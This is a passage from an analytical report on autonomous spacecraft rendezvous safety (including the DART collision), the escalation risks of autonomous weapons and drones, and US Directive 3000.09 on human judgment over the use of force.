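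The planning software then looks for the burns that will take the chaser to the next waypoint with the least fuel. In model predictive control, a common method, it plans many steps ahead but carries out only the first, then measures again and makes a new plan. Each plan must satisfy limits such as the thrusters' power and a keep-out zone around the target, which the chaser may not enter. To dock, the chaser needs an exception, usually a cone-shaped corridor to the docking port. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) plans the last manoeuvre before the keep-out zone so that the chaser will be inside its cone with 99 per cent confidence. The remaining 1 per cent risk is tolerable only if the chaser can detect that it is outside the cone and back away.

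Before each burn, a second program can check the plan. In the AVANTI design, a separate safety monitor predicts the orbit that would follow and lets the burn go ahead only if

(expected closest distance) − 3*σ* > *M*

where *σ* is the uncertainty in that distance and *M* is a safety margin. The distance leaves out any separation along the flight path, which is the hardest part to predict. With an expected distance of 300 metres, an uncertainty of 50 metres and a margin of 100 metres, the burn passes, because 150 is more than 100. If the uncertainty grows to 70 metres, the same burn fails, because only 90 metres remain.

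If the burn passes, the chaser may still have to turn before firing if its thrusters all point one way, as the AVANTI satellite's do. The next round of measurements shows whether the burn had the intended effect.

ADRAS-J also had an abort routine. If its software detected a fault while the satellite was within a set distance of the rocket stage, it fired the thrusters to move the satellite away. Astroscale designed several of these escape manoeuvres because the safe direction depends on where the satellite is and how it is moving.

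### Paths that stay safe without an engine

An escape manoeuvre requires a working engine, so mission planners prefer passively safe paths, on which a chaser that loses all control will still miss its target for a set time. Goggin and McClain (2019), in *Rendezvous Mission Risk Reduction Through Passively Safe Orbital Rendezvous*, assess a path by the total probability of a collision after such a failure. *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control* (2022) traces the idea of passive safety to the Apollo missions.

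Designers usually allow for the uncertainty along the flight path by separating the satellites in the other two directions. The chaser spirals around the target's path. It is off to one side when it is level with the target, and above or below when it crosses the target's orbital plane, so it can drift forwards or backwards by an unknown amount without hitting the target. The German TanDEM-X satellites, for example, fly in this kind of formation.

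How long the path must stay safe depends on how soon someone can help. AVANTI required the path to stay safe for 24 hours, so that controllers would have time to notice the problem and respond. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a study of rendezvous planning with language models, requires only one orbit and checks the chaser's drift at 50 evenly spaced moments. In a 93-minute orbit, the checks are almost two minutes apart, so a chaser moving at 1 metre per second could cross a small keep-out zone between them. *OrbitTAMP* notes that planners could add continuous checks, but it does not test them.

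A path can also be less safe than its designers calculated. *Unified Relative Orbital Element Framework for Eccentric Formation Flying* (2026) simulated an earlier formation in oval orbits that was designed to be safe, with a keep-out radius of 500 metres. When the simulation included a leftover error of 100 metres, the formation broke that limit in every orbit tested. The study's own design never broke the limit because it allows for the way such errors grow in an oval orbit.

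### Darkness and uncooperative targets

Spacecraft in low orbits often pass through the Earth's shadow and can stay there for more than half an hour per revolution. A camera that relies on sunlight loses the target during this time, so the chaser has to continue on its prediction of where the target is. A velocity error of 1 centimetre per second can throw that prediction off by tens of metres before sunlight returns. AVANTI's designers had to plan for eclipses all year round.

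An uncooperative target is even harder to approach because it has no reflectors to aim at, shares no position data and may be tumbling. In June 2024 ADRAS-J began to circle the rocket stage at 50 metres, but aborted about a third of the way round after an unexpected problem with its orientation. On a later approach it reached a distance of 15 metres, and Astroscale reports that a problem with its orientation relative to the stage triggered a second abort.

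Astroscale presents the aborts as proof that its collision avoidance works, and they are good evidence of that, since the satellite got away safely both times. But the satellite also twice broke off a planned manoeuvre near an object that, like the targets in the Victus Haze exercise, was not trying to escape.

### The DART collision

Misjudged distance caused the best-documented failure of an autonomous approach. On 15 April 2005 NASA launched DART, a $110 million spacecraft built by Orbital Sciences, to approach an old communications satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART hit the satellite less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission and met none of the 14 requirements for close operations.

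The trouble began with a GPS receiver that measured DART's velocity wrongly by about 0.6 metres per second. In a 400-kilometre orbit, a real change of that size in forward speed would shift a spacecraft's position by about 10 kilometres per revolution. When DART's estimated and measured positions differed too much, its software reset the estimate to the GPS data, including the wrong velocity. The estimate then went wrong again, and the cycle repeated about every three minutes. A late software change that the team had not properly tested gave too much weight to the estimates and kept them from recovering. DART repeatedly fired its thrusters to correct errors that were mostly in its own calculations.

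DART also had a close-range sensor that bounced laser light off reflectors on MUBLCOM. At first this sensor supplied only the satellite's direction. It would also supply the distance once DART had flown through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind the satellite, but the sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres. DART had an increasingly accurate direction but a useless estimate of the distance, so it steered straight at the satellite. It hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

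DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact. If its speed was constant, the spacecraft was then about 125 metres from MUBLCOM. But the system used the same navigation data as the guidance software, so it could not take effective action. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision-avoidance sensor that is completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

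AVANTI's monitor partly meets that recommendation. It runs separately from the guidance software and starts from an estimate that controllers send up. But the controllers get that estimate largely from pictures taken by the same camera the guidance software uses, so a faulty camera could cause errors in both programs.

Ground operators had noticed problems with DART's navigation before its final approach, but they could not intervene because the spacecraft could not receive commands. Its designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy, though by the usual distinction DART was closer to an automated machine than an autonomous one. Its software, much of which came from a rocket, was mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands, and it had no good way to respond when events did not match the sequence. A command link would have given the operators a chance to call off the approach,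 although gaps in contact meant that a rescue was not guaranteed.

Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that "there was not one single cause", according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006). Several of the errors involved tests that assumed equipment would either work or fail completely. For example, the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. The team had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly. Slightly wrong data was more dangerous than no data because the software kept using it.

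### Learned planners in simulation

Researchers have recently tried to add learning without giving a neural network direct control of the engine. In *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025), Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues let an operator describe the desired approach in ordinary words. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, proposes a path. A conventional optimiser then changes it into a nearby path that satisfies the safety limits. In simulation and in tests with free-flying robots, over 90 per cent of the paths matched the command.

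Splitting the work between the network and the optimiser is sensible, because a path can be safe even if the network misinterprets a command. But almost one command in ten might produce the wrong behaviour, such as a safe flight to the wrong place. The safety guarantee also applies only when the optimiser finds a solution. If the estimated distance to the target is as wrong as DART's was, the optimiser will produce a path that it wrongly calculates to be safe.

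Sportelli and colleagues tested a similar division of work against an opponent. A pursuing spacecraft had to reach a target that occasionally dodged, while a guard spacecraft tried to block it. The learned layer adjusted the settings of a model predictive controller, such as the penalty for coming close to the guard, and the controller calculated the thrust. The method won its competition and did better than controllers with fixed settings.

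The team let the controller enter the keep-out zone around the guard at a high penalty. With a hard limit, the guard could have manoeuvred so that no permitted path existed, leaving the controller without a solution. A soft limit is reasonable in the contest's simulator, which was based on the game *Kerbal Space Program*. In orbit, an opponent could exploit it to force the spacecraft to abandon the approach or risk a collision.

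### A neural network in orbit

Much less software based on machine learning has flown. Whitney and Melville (2025) found in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that researchers had tested reinforcement learning for satellites almost entirely in simulation. Whitney and Melville contrast this with StarFOX, an experiment in which four small satellites tracked their relative positions in orbit without GPS or guidance from the ground. StarFOX used conventional algorithms and no machine learning.

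In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite made of standard units, within a single orbit and without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). The laboratory had trained the network by reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation and on the ground before uploading it to the satellite. AFRL says the network turned the satellite as its mission required and avoided "hazardous conditions", but it gives no figures for accuracy and doesn't say what the hazards were.

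AFRL does not claim to be the first, and a team in Würzburg, Germany, had already flown a neural network trained the same way to control the orientation of its InnoCube satellite. The team called it a world first, according to GPS Daily's *AI developed controller directs satellite in pioneering in orbit maneuver*.

During an approach, a chaser's orientation determines where its camera points and which way its thrusters push. If the chaser is pointing 5 degrees off during a burn of 0.28 metres per second, about 2.4 centimetres per second of the push goes sideways. But turning a satellite is much easier than approaching another one. A satellite can usually turn back after a wrong turn, but a wrong burn changes its orbit and takes fuel to correct. AFRL reports no engine burns, no second spacecraft and no navigation relative to a target, so the flight provides little evidence about whether the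 network could carry out a rendezvous.

The flight also carried two safety systems. A "watchdog" was meant to detect when the network was approaching a situation its developers had not verified, so that a backup could take over. The "guardrails" were runtime assurance systems meant to override the network near set limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", recording how they would have responded without controlling anything. The test could show whether they raised alarms at sensible moments, but not whether a handover to the backup would work.

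Whitney and Melville had instead run the network itself in shadow mode. It flew on a CubeSat the size of a loaf of bread and chose between drifting, charging the batteries and slowing the wheels that turn the satellite. It could not act on its choices, so a mistake could do no harm. They propose that such a network should next recommend actions for people to approve, and only later act alone, limited to types of action that people have approved in advance. AFRL says its future flights will be more complex, but has not announced whether the watchdog and guardrails will be able to intervene.

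## How autonomy could change the risk of escalation

If an unmanned aircraft or satellite damages another state's property, that state's leaders have to decide whether it was an attack and how to respond. The situation escalates if either side then uses more force or extends the fighting to new places. Autonomy could change how often such incidents happen, how quickly one leads to another, and how strongly leaders react.

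There is little direct evidence about how autonomy affects the risk of escalation. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is too early to assess AI's effect on nuclear stability empirically. Researchers rely instead on past crises, wargames, and accidents with other automated systems.

### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability means that rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. War is still possible, but it should happen only if someone deliberately chooses it.

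Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first. Suppose a state's leaders expect a loss of 60 (in arbitrary units) if they attack first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if neither attacks. If *p* is the chance that the enemy will attack, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so attacking first looks better only when *p* is above 60 per cent. Suppose a new weapon then gives whoever strikes first a bigger advantage and changes the losses to 30 and 150. The threshold falls to 20 per cent, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to start a war, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

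Arms-race stability concerns the build-up of weapons before a crisis. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote a US Office of Technology Assessment definition under which a deployment is destabilising if a rival is likely to respond with its own and the first state is then likely to deploy even more. Arms-race stability and crisis stability affect each other. For example, the Cold War arms race produced missiles with several warheads, which made a first strike more tempting because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's.

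### Fighting faster than leaders can consult

Autonomous weapons could make it more dangerous for a state to wait before attacking. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. During a war, the fear of losing quickly could push its leaders towards using nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has warned that the same fear could lead nuclear states to automate a first strike.

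Leaders could also lose control of a war that has already begun if combat becomes too fast for people to keep up. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". Autonomy could also make a war harder to end, because a ceasefire works only if the order reaches the forces, and a jammed aircraft might still be carrying out its previous order.

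False alarms are the best evidence that time matters. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. According to Altmann and Sauer, the causes of such false alarms ranged from sunlight reflecting off clouds to a training tape loaded by accident. People had time to check because a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours.

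These were warnings of nuclear attack, however. In an air battle, no president approves each shot, and officers act under rules that leaders set in advance. Officers can also act without their leaders' approval, even when no software is involved. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy said that the United States should bomb the missile sites if they fired on more planes.

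Autonomy could make a bigger difference to how many engagements take place before leaders hear about the first. If each takes 100 seconds from detection to launch, as in the earlier CCA example, and headquarters needs ten minutes to find out and order a halt, one group of aircraft could carry out six in a row, and several groups could do so at once.

### Systems that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer are especially worried about swarms of opposing drones that operate close together in a crisis. Each side's software would have to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second and might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. Neither side could test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because neither would have the other's software. Some researchers call the possible result a "flash war", a term used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

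The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. In a smaller and simpler case in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price about 27 per cent above the other seller's, and the other priced its copy just below the first. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by almost 1.27 in every round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds.

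Exchanges of fire can grow in the same way. If each engagement provokes an average of 0.5 more, a chain will contain an average of two engagements in total, or 1/(1 − 0.5). If each provokes an average of 0.9 more, the average total is ten. If each provokes more than one on average, the chain can keep growing until the aircraft run out of missiles or someone stops it.

Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices move too quickly. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above the states could suspend fighting this way in a war. But the comparison with trading is imperfect, because designers can program a threatened aircraft to turn away instead of shooting. If the US Air Force keeps its promise that a person will decide on every weapon release, collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) could not exchange fire automatically, but they could still manoeuvre in ways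 that alarm each other's operators.

Even a very reliable system could cause an incident if rival forces meet often enough. Suppose each encounter has a 0.1 per cent chance of an unintended engagement, and the encounters are independent. The chance of at least one in 1,000 encounters is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. (The 0.1 per cent is invented for illustration.)

Mistakes by autonomous aircraft are probably not independent of one another. All the aircraft in a fleet may run the same software, so a situation that confuses one could confuse the others on the same day. Encounters also become more frequent in a crisis, and an enemy may deliberately repeat whatever caused the first mistake. But commanders would probably change the software or its orders after a mistake, which could make another less likely.

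Suppose there are ten encounters a day for 100 days, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an unintended engagement. The chance of at least one unintended engagement is 63 per cent, and the chance of two or more on the same day is less than half a per cent. Now suppose instead that each day has a 1 per cent chance of conditions that confuse the software, in which case each encounter has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, and that nothing goes wrong on other days. The average risk per encounter is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one unintended engagement falls to 48 per cent, but the chance of two or more on the same day rises to 23 per cent. Leaders might accept that one shootdown was an accident, but two on the same day would look much more like an attack.

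### Losing a machine instead of a crew

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state that sends them. But leaders could also be less likely to retaliate when they lose a drone, since it has no crew aboard.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the second idea with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a US response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. The scenarios differed only in what was lost, which was an unarmed Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 with all four people aboard for the other three.

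| Team's plan or discussion | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery mission | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about causing unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Most of the teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak, and they proposed responses such as diplomatic protests, a show of force and a higher alert level. But one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

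Seven games are too few for firm conclusions, but the result would be surprising if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three teams with a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

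#### Iran, 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World (2022) argues that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war. Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and added that a crew would have made a big difference.

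But the two countries came close to a more violent outcome. Trump said he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people would die. With a lower estimate of deaths, he might have gone ahead with them over the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander also claimed that his forces could have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to. If so, the absence of a crew may have made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to retaliate.

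Russia's reactions to Turkey in 2015 followed a similar pattern. It publicly ignored the loss of a drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet in November. Losing a crew does not always lead to strikes, though. When North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

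#### More incidents, but milder ones?

In a later talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. The overall risk depends on the size of both effects, and neither is known. For example, if drones led to four times as many shootdowns, the risk of war would fall if each shootdown were less than a quarter as likely to escalate.

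These results may also not apply to CCAs. The Predator in the game was unarmed and cost about $4 million, while a CCA carries missiles and costs at least five times as much. CCAs also fly with crewed fighters, so a missile fired at the group could kill a pilot. One team that had lost a drone planned to escort future drone missions with fighters, which would put crews back within reach of Katunia's missiles. Lin-Greenberg adds that states may stop holding back after repeated losses, especially if they have few drones.

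### Signals between people and machines

To avoid war without giving way, leaders try to show what they will fight for and when they are ready to stop. RAND, an American research organisation, explored how autonomy might affect these signals in a wargame that it described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, gives the main moves:

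1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. This had little effect.
2. Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode during a joint exercise. China simply watched.
3. China's AI system directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
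4. China escalated to submarine warfare. An unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank, and China shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and US fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. China declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than autonomous ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially when an enemy is signaling that it wants to de-escalate. For example, Laird writes that if one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, software designed to exploit every opportunity might respond by attacking harder.

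Players in the RAND game used autonomy settings to show resolve. Giving up the ability to hold back can make a threat more believable, but only if the enemy knows about it. An aircraft looks the same from outside whether or not its software needs permission to fire, so the enemy would have to trust the other side's claim about how the software is set.

Uncertainty about whether a person or the software chose to fire can also help leaders avoid a war. A government whose aircraft fires by mistake can blame the software, and its rival can accept the explanation without looking weak. But a government could make the same excuse for a deliberate attack, so rivals may stop believing it after the first few incidents.

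One game cannot separate the effects of autonomy from those of the players' other choices. China left more decisions to machines, but it was also the more aggressive side from the start. The first deaths came after the Japanese and American side lost unmanned aircraft and decided to sink a crewed submarine. This fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that restraint has limits when drone losses are repeated.

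According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considers escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are most exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The current CCA plan is closer to the safer arrangement, because people decide whether to release weapons and the CCAs can fly ahead of the crewed fighters.

### Pressure to remove human approval

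In RAND's wargame, the side that relied more on human decisions escalated less, but it also let China take the initiative. Commanders who expect to lose the initiative this way in a real war might want to remove the requirement for human approval. Jamming gives them another reason to remove it, because it can block permission to fire.

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. But he added that the country might have to decide how to compete with a rival that was more willing to delegate. Both sides might prefer that everyone require human approval, but neither can easily check whether the other still does.

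*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no arms race in military AI, but that believing in one could still lead competitors to cut corners on testing. A poorly tested system would be more likely to make a mistake that could start a crisis.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep a human fail-safe. Shooting faster is an advantage only if the software usually picks the right targets, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that an autonomous system could attack friendly forces faster than anyone could stop it.

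### Would nuclear states take the risk?

Altmann and Sauer think that autonomous swarms could encourage deliberate surprise attacks as well as accidents. Swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and could overwhelm a defence by attacking from many directions at once. They might also threaten nuclear forces by damaging exposed parts such as antennas and sensors. Even if an attacker had little hope of disarming its enemy this way, the possibility could make both sides more nervous.

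A conventional attack could also look like the start of a nuclear one. Laird imagines NATO using autonomous swarms against air defences and command centres in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, to help push back a Russian invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks as these targets. Leaders in Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disable those forces, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons before they lost the ability to.

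Horowitz is less certain that AI will make nuclear war more likely. He thinks the effect depends mainly on whether a state trusts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident that some of its missiles would survive has less reason to respond instantly to a warning, and so less reason to let software speed up the response. A state that fears losing all of them may accept much more dangerous uses of AI.

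He also expects the risk to change over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves and fail to catch its mistakes because of automation bias. Later they may trust it too little even though it has improved. The risk should be lowest when people's trust matches the technology's performance.

These arguments are more compatible than they seem. Horowitz says that confidence in a second strike makes states more careful, while Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms could damage that confidence, partly by threatening submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Horowitz's reason for caution remains strong unless autonomous weapons can find or disable many nuclear forces, in which case, by his reasoning, states will take more risks. The CCA's first job is air combat alongside fighters, which threatens nuclear forces much less directly than hunting submarines or attacking command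 centres.

### Why incidents in orbit are hard to interpret

A satellite can approach another to inspect it, refuel it or attack it, and all three may require the same path, so observers cannot determine the purpose of the Russian and Chinese approaches from tracking alone. In September 2026 the US announced that it has weapons of an undisclosed type in orbit, which gives rivals a similar reason to suspect American satellites.

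The stakes are highest near satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, calls this overlap "entanglement" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). For example, American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack and help defend against conventional missiles. An enemy might disable one to help its own conventional missiles get through. American officials could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike, and without the satellite they would find it harder to check whether one was coming.

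The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that attacks on warning systems could be serious enough for the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Even an unarmed inspection satellite could therefore cause alarm near an early-warning satellite, and a collision caused by a navigation error would cause more.

A collision or an attack can also create debris that harms countries with no part in the dispute. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, it created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Fragments in geosynchronous orbit can stay there almost indefinitely, so they would remain a danger long after the fighting ended.

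Debris also makes it harder to find out why a satellite has failed. If one goes silent, the cause might be a fault, a collision, jamming or an attack, and investigators may need days to tell which. Suppose a type of satellite breaks down without warning about once every ten years, or on one day in 3,650. If leaders think the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a fault is about 270 times as likely as an attack. If a crisis leads them to put that chance at one in 1,000, an attack is almost four times as likely as a fault. The evidence is the same in both cases, so their conclusion depends mostly on how likely they thought an attack was before the satellite failed.

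Orbital motion gives leaders more time, because an approach usually takes hours or days, though missile interceptors in orbit are an exception. Nobody is aboard a satellite, so its loss might also provoke less anger than the loss of a crew. But Lin-Greenberg's results may not apply to an early-warning satellite. His players were willing to lose a Predator because they considered it easy to replace, and losing it did not leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear attack.

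### Measures that could reduce the risk

Rivals can agree on some safeguards without trusting each other, because neither benefits from an accidental war. Horowitz points to the Cold War, when such agreements became known as confidence-building measures. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

#### Hotlines

Moscow and Washington set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A call cannot stop an exchange of fire that lasts 100 seconds, but it might prevent another. A government that needs three days to analyse its aircraft's records cannot give a convincing explanation of what happened in the first hour, so a good hotline would also require fast access to those records.

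#### Notification

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give states a forum to share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) also recommends that states disclose deployments and the broad capabilities of their autonomous weapons.

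A state could announce a close approach in orbit beforehand, giving its purpose and expected path. The announcement might be false, but other states could at least check the path against tracking data. If announcements became normal, an unannounced approach would be a better warning sign than it is now. The main obstacle is secrecy, since a state that wants to inspect a rival's satellite may not want the rival to prepare for it.

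#### Keep-out distances

Two aircraft closing at 500 metres per second would cover 50 kilometres in 100 seconds. Satellites can take much longer to close the same distance. A satellite flying 1 kilometre below another gains about 9.4 kilometres on it per revolution, so it needs more than five revolutions to gain 50 kilometres. This takes about eight hours at an altitude of 400 kilometres and more than five days in geosynchronous orbit, though the satellite could approach faster by using more fuel.

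States would also have to agree on what to do when someone breaks the limit. Firing automatically would be dangerous, because a navigation error like DART's could carry a satellite across the boundary while its software calculated that it was moving away. A breach should instead lead to a call and closer tracking, while the threatened satellite moves away if it has enough fuel.

#### Limits on autonomous fire

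Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement that would restrict encounters between autonomous weapons and forbid them from attacking nuclear forces. They doubt that states would give up so much military capability, and they prefer a complete ban. Either measure would be hard to verify, because a state could change its software within minutes of an inspection. They therefore suggest that weapons keep secure records of the data they exchange with their operators. After a suspected violation, a state would hand the encrypted records to an international organisation. The records could help establish who made a decision, but probably too late to calm a fast-moving crisis.

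A state could still benefit from limiting its own weapons without an agreement. Suppose each engagement by side A provokes an average of 1.2 by side B, and each by B provokes 1.2 by A. The number of new engagements then grows by a factor of 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2) every time both sides respond. If A requires human approval before its aircraft return fire, and this cuts A's average response to 0.5, the factor falls to 0.6 (1.2 × 0.5) and the exchange tends to die out even if B changes nothing. However, A would probably lose more aircraft if an attack by B was deliberate.

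## National rules on who may authorise force

A government can limit its own autonomous weapons without a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for much stricter rules, the United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy for this, in 2012. The latest known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which also defines the US weapon categories. It sets conditions for design and testing and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

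### What testing must show

The testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too, so a CCA has to meet them even if an operator selects all its targets. The armed forces need "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
- finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input;
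- be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI software with new data. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

The directive does not put a number on "sufficient confidence". It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability, but does not set those standards. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the number chosen. By the rule used earlier for learned air combat, showing that a system meets a limit of one wrong target in 100 engagements would take about 300 tests without a mistake, while a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

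After the first full round of operational trials, engineers who change the software must show that they have not weakened its critical safety features, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order separate tests of any new mode. This is especially relevant to CCAs because the Air Force wants to update their mission software often.

### Who reviews autonomous weapons

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The table shows the main things the Department of Defense requires them to verify each time.

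| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
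| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Safety | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target | Staff are monitoring for changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Full legal review complete |

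Formal development usually begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design. "Fielding" means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A company could therefore build and fly an experimental aircraft that selects its own targets before the three officials consider it.

An approval covers a particular weapon and its intended use. The armed forces must repeat both reviews if they later make substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or if they expect substantially different countermeasures. They must also repeat them if they give a semi-autonomous weapon an autonomous mode, unless the new use is exempt. CSIS warned in 2024 that adding such a mode to a CCA could be a minor software update. It would still be a major administrative step under the directive. Officials have to judge for themselves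 which changes count as "substantial".

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, again by selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

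These weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment. The Pentagon also expects the responsible service to record why an exemption applies, both before development and before fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The testing rules still apply, as does the separate rule that each service must review the legality of its weapons. But the waiver would remove the approvals that involve officials outside the service that wants the weapon.

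### Human judgment without approval of each shot

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, because the directive also sets out a review for approving autonomous weapons, which by definition select and engage targets without further intervention.

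Commanders can exercise their judgment well before the fighting starts. The reviewers must consider a weapon's planned use as well as its design, so a commander's choice of area, time and permitted targets can count as exercising judgment. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level of judgment could differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

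The directive therefore allows orders such as attacking any hostile fighter within a given circle or protecting a tanker, but a CCA that could carry them out would usually need senior review.

The Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every CCA weapon release. If it dropped that promise, it would need a senior review to let the software choose targets, unless the aircraft were only defending itself or others under one of the exemptions. It would not need a review if the software only chose when to fire at a target the pilot had selected.

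### Three vehicles under the directive

#### An aircraft whose pilot selects every target

This aircraft needs no senior review because it is semi-autonomous, and an exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously.

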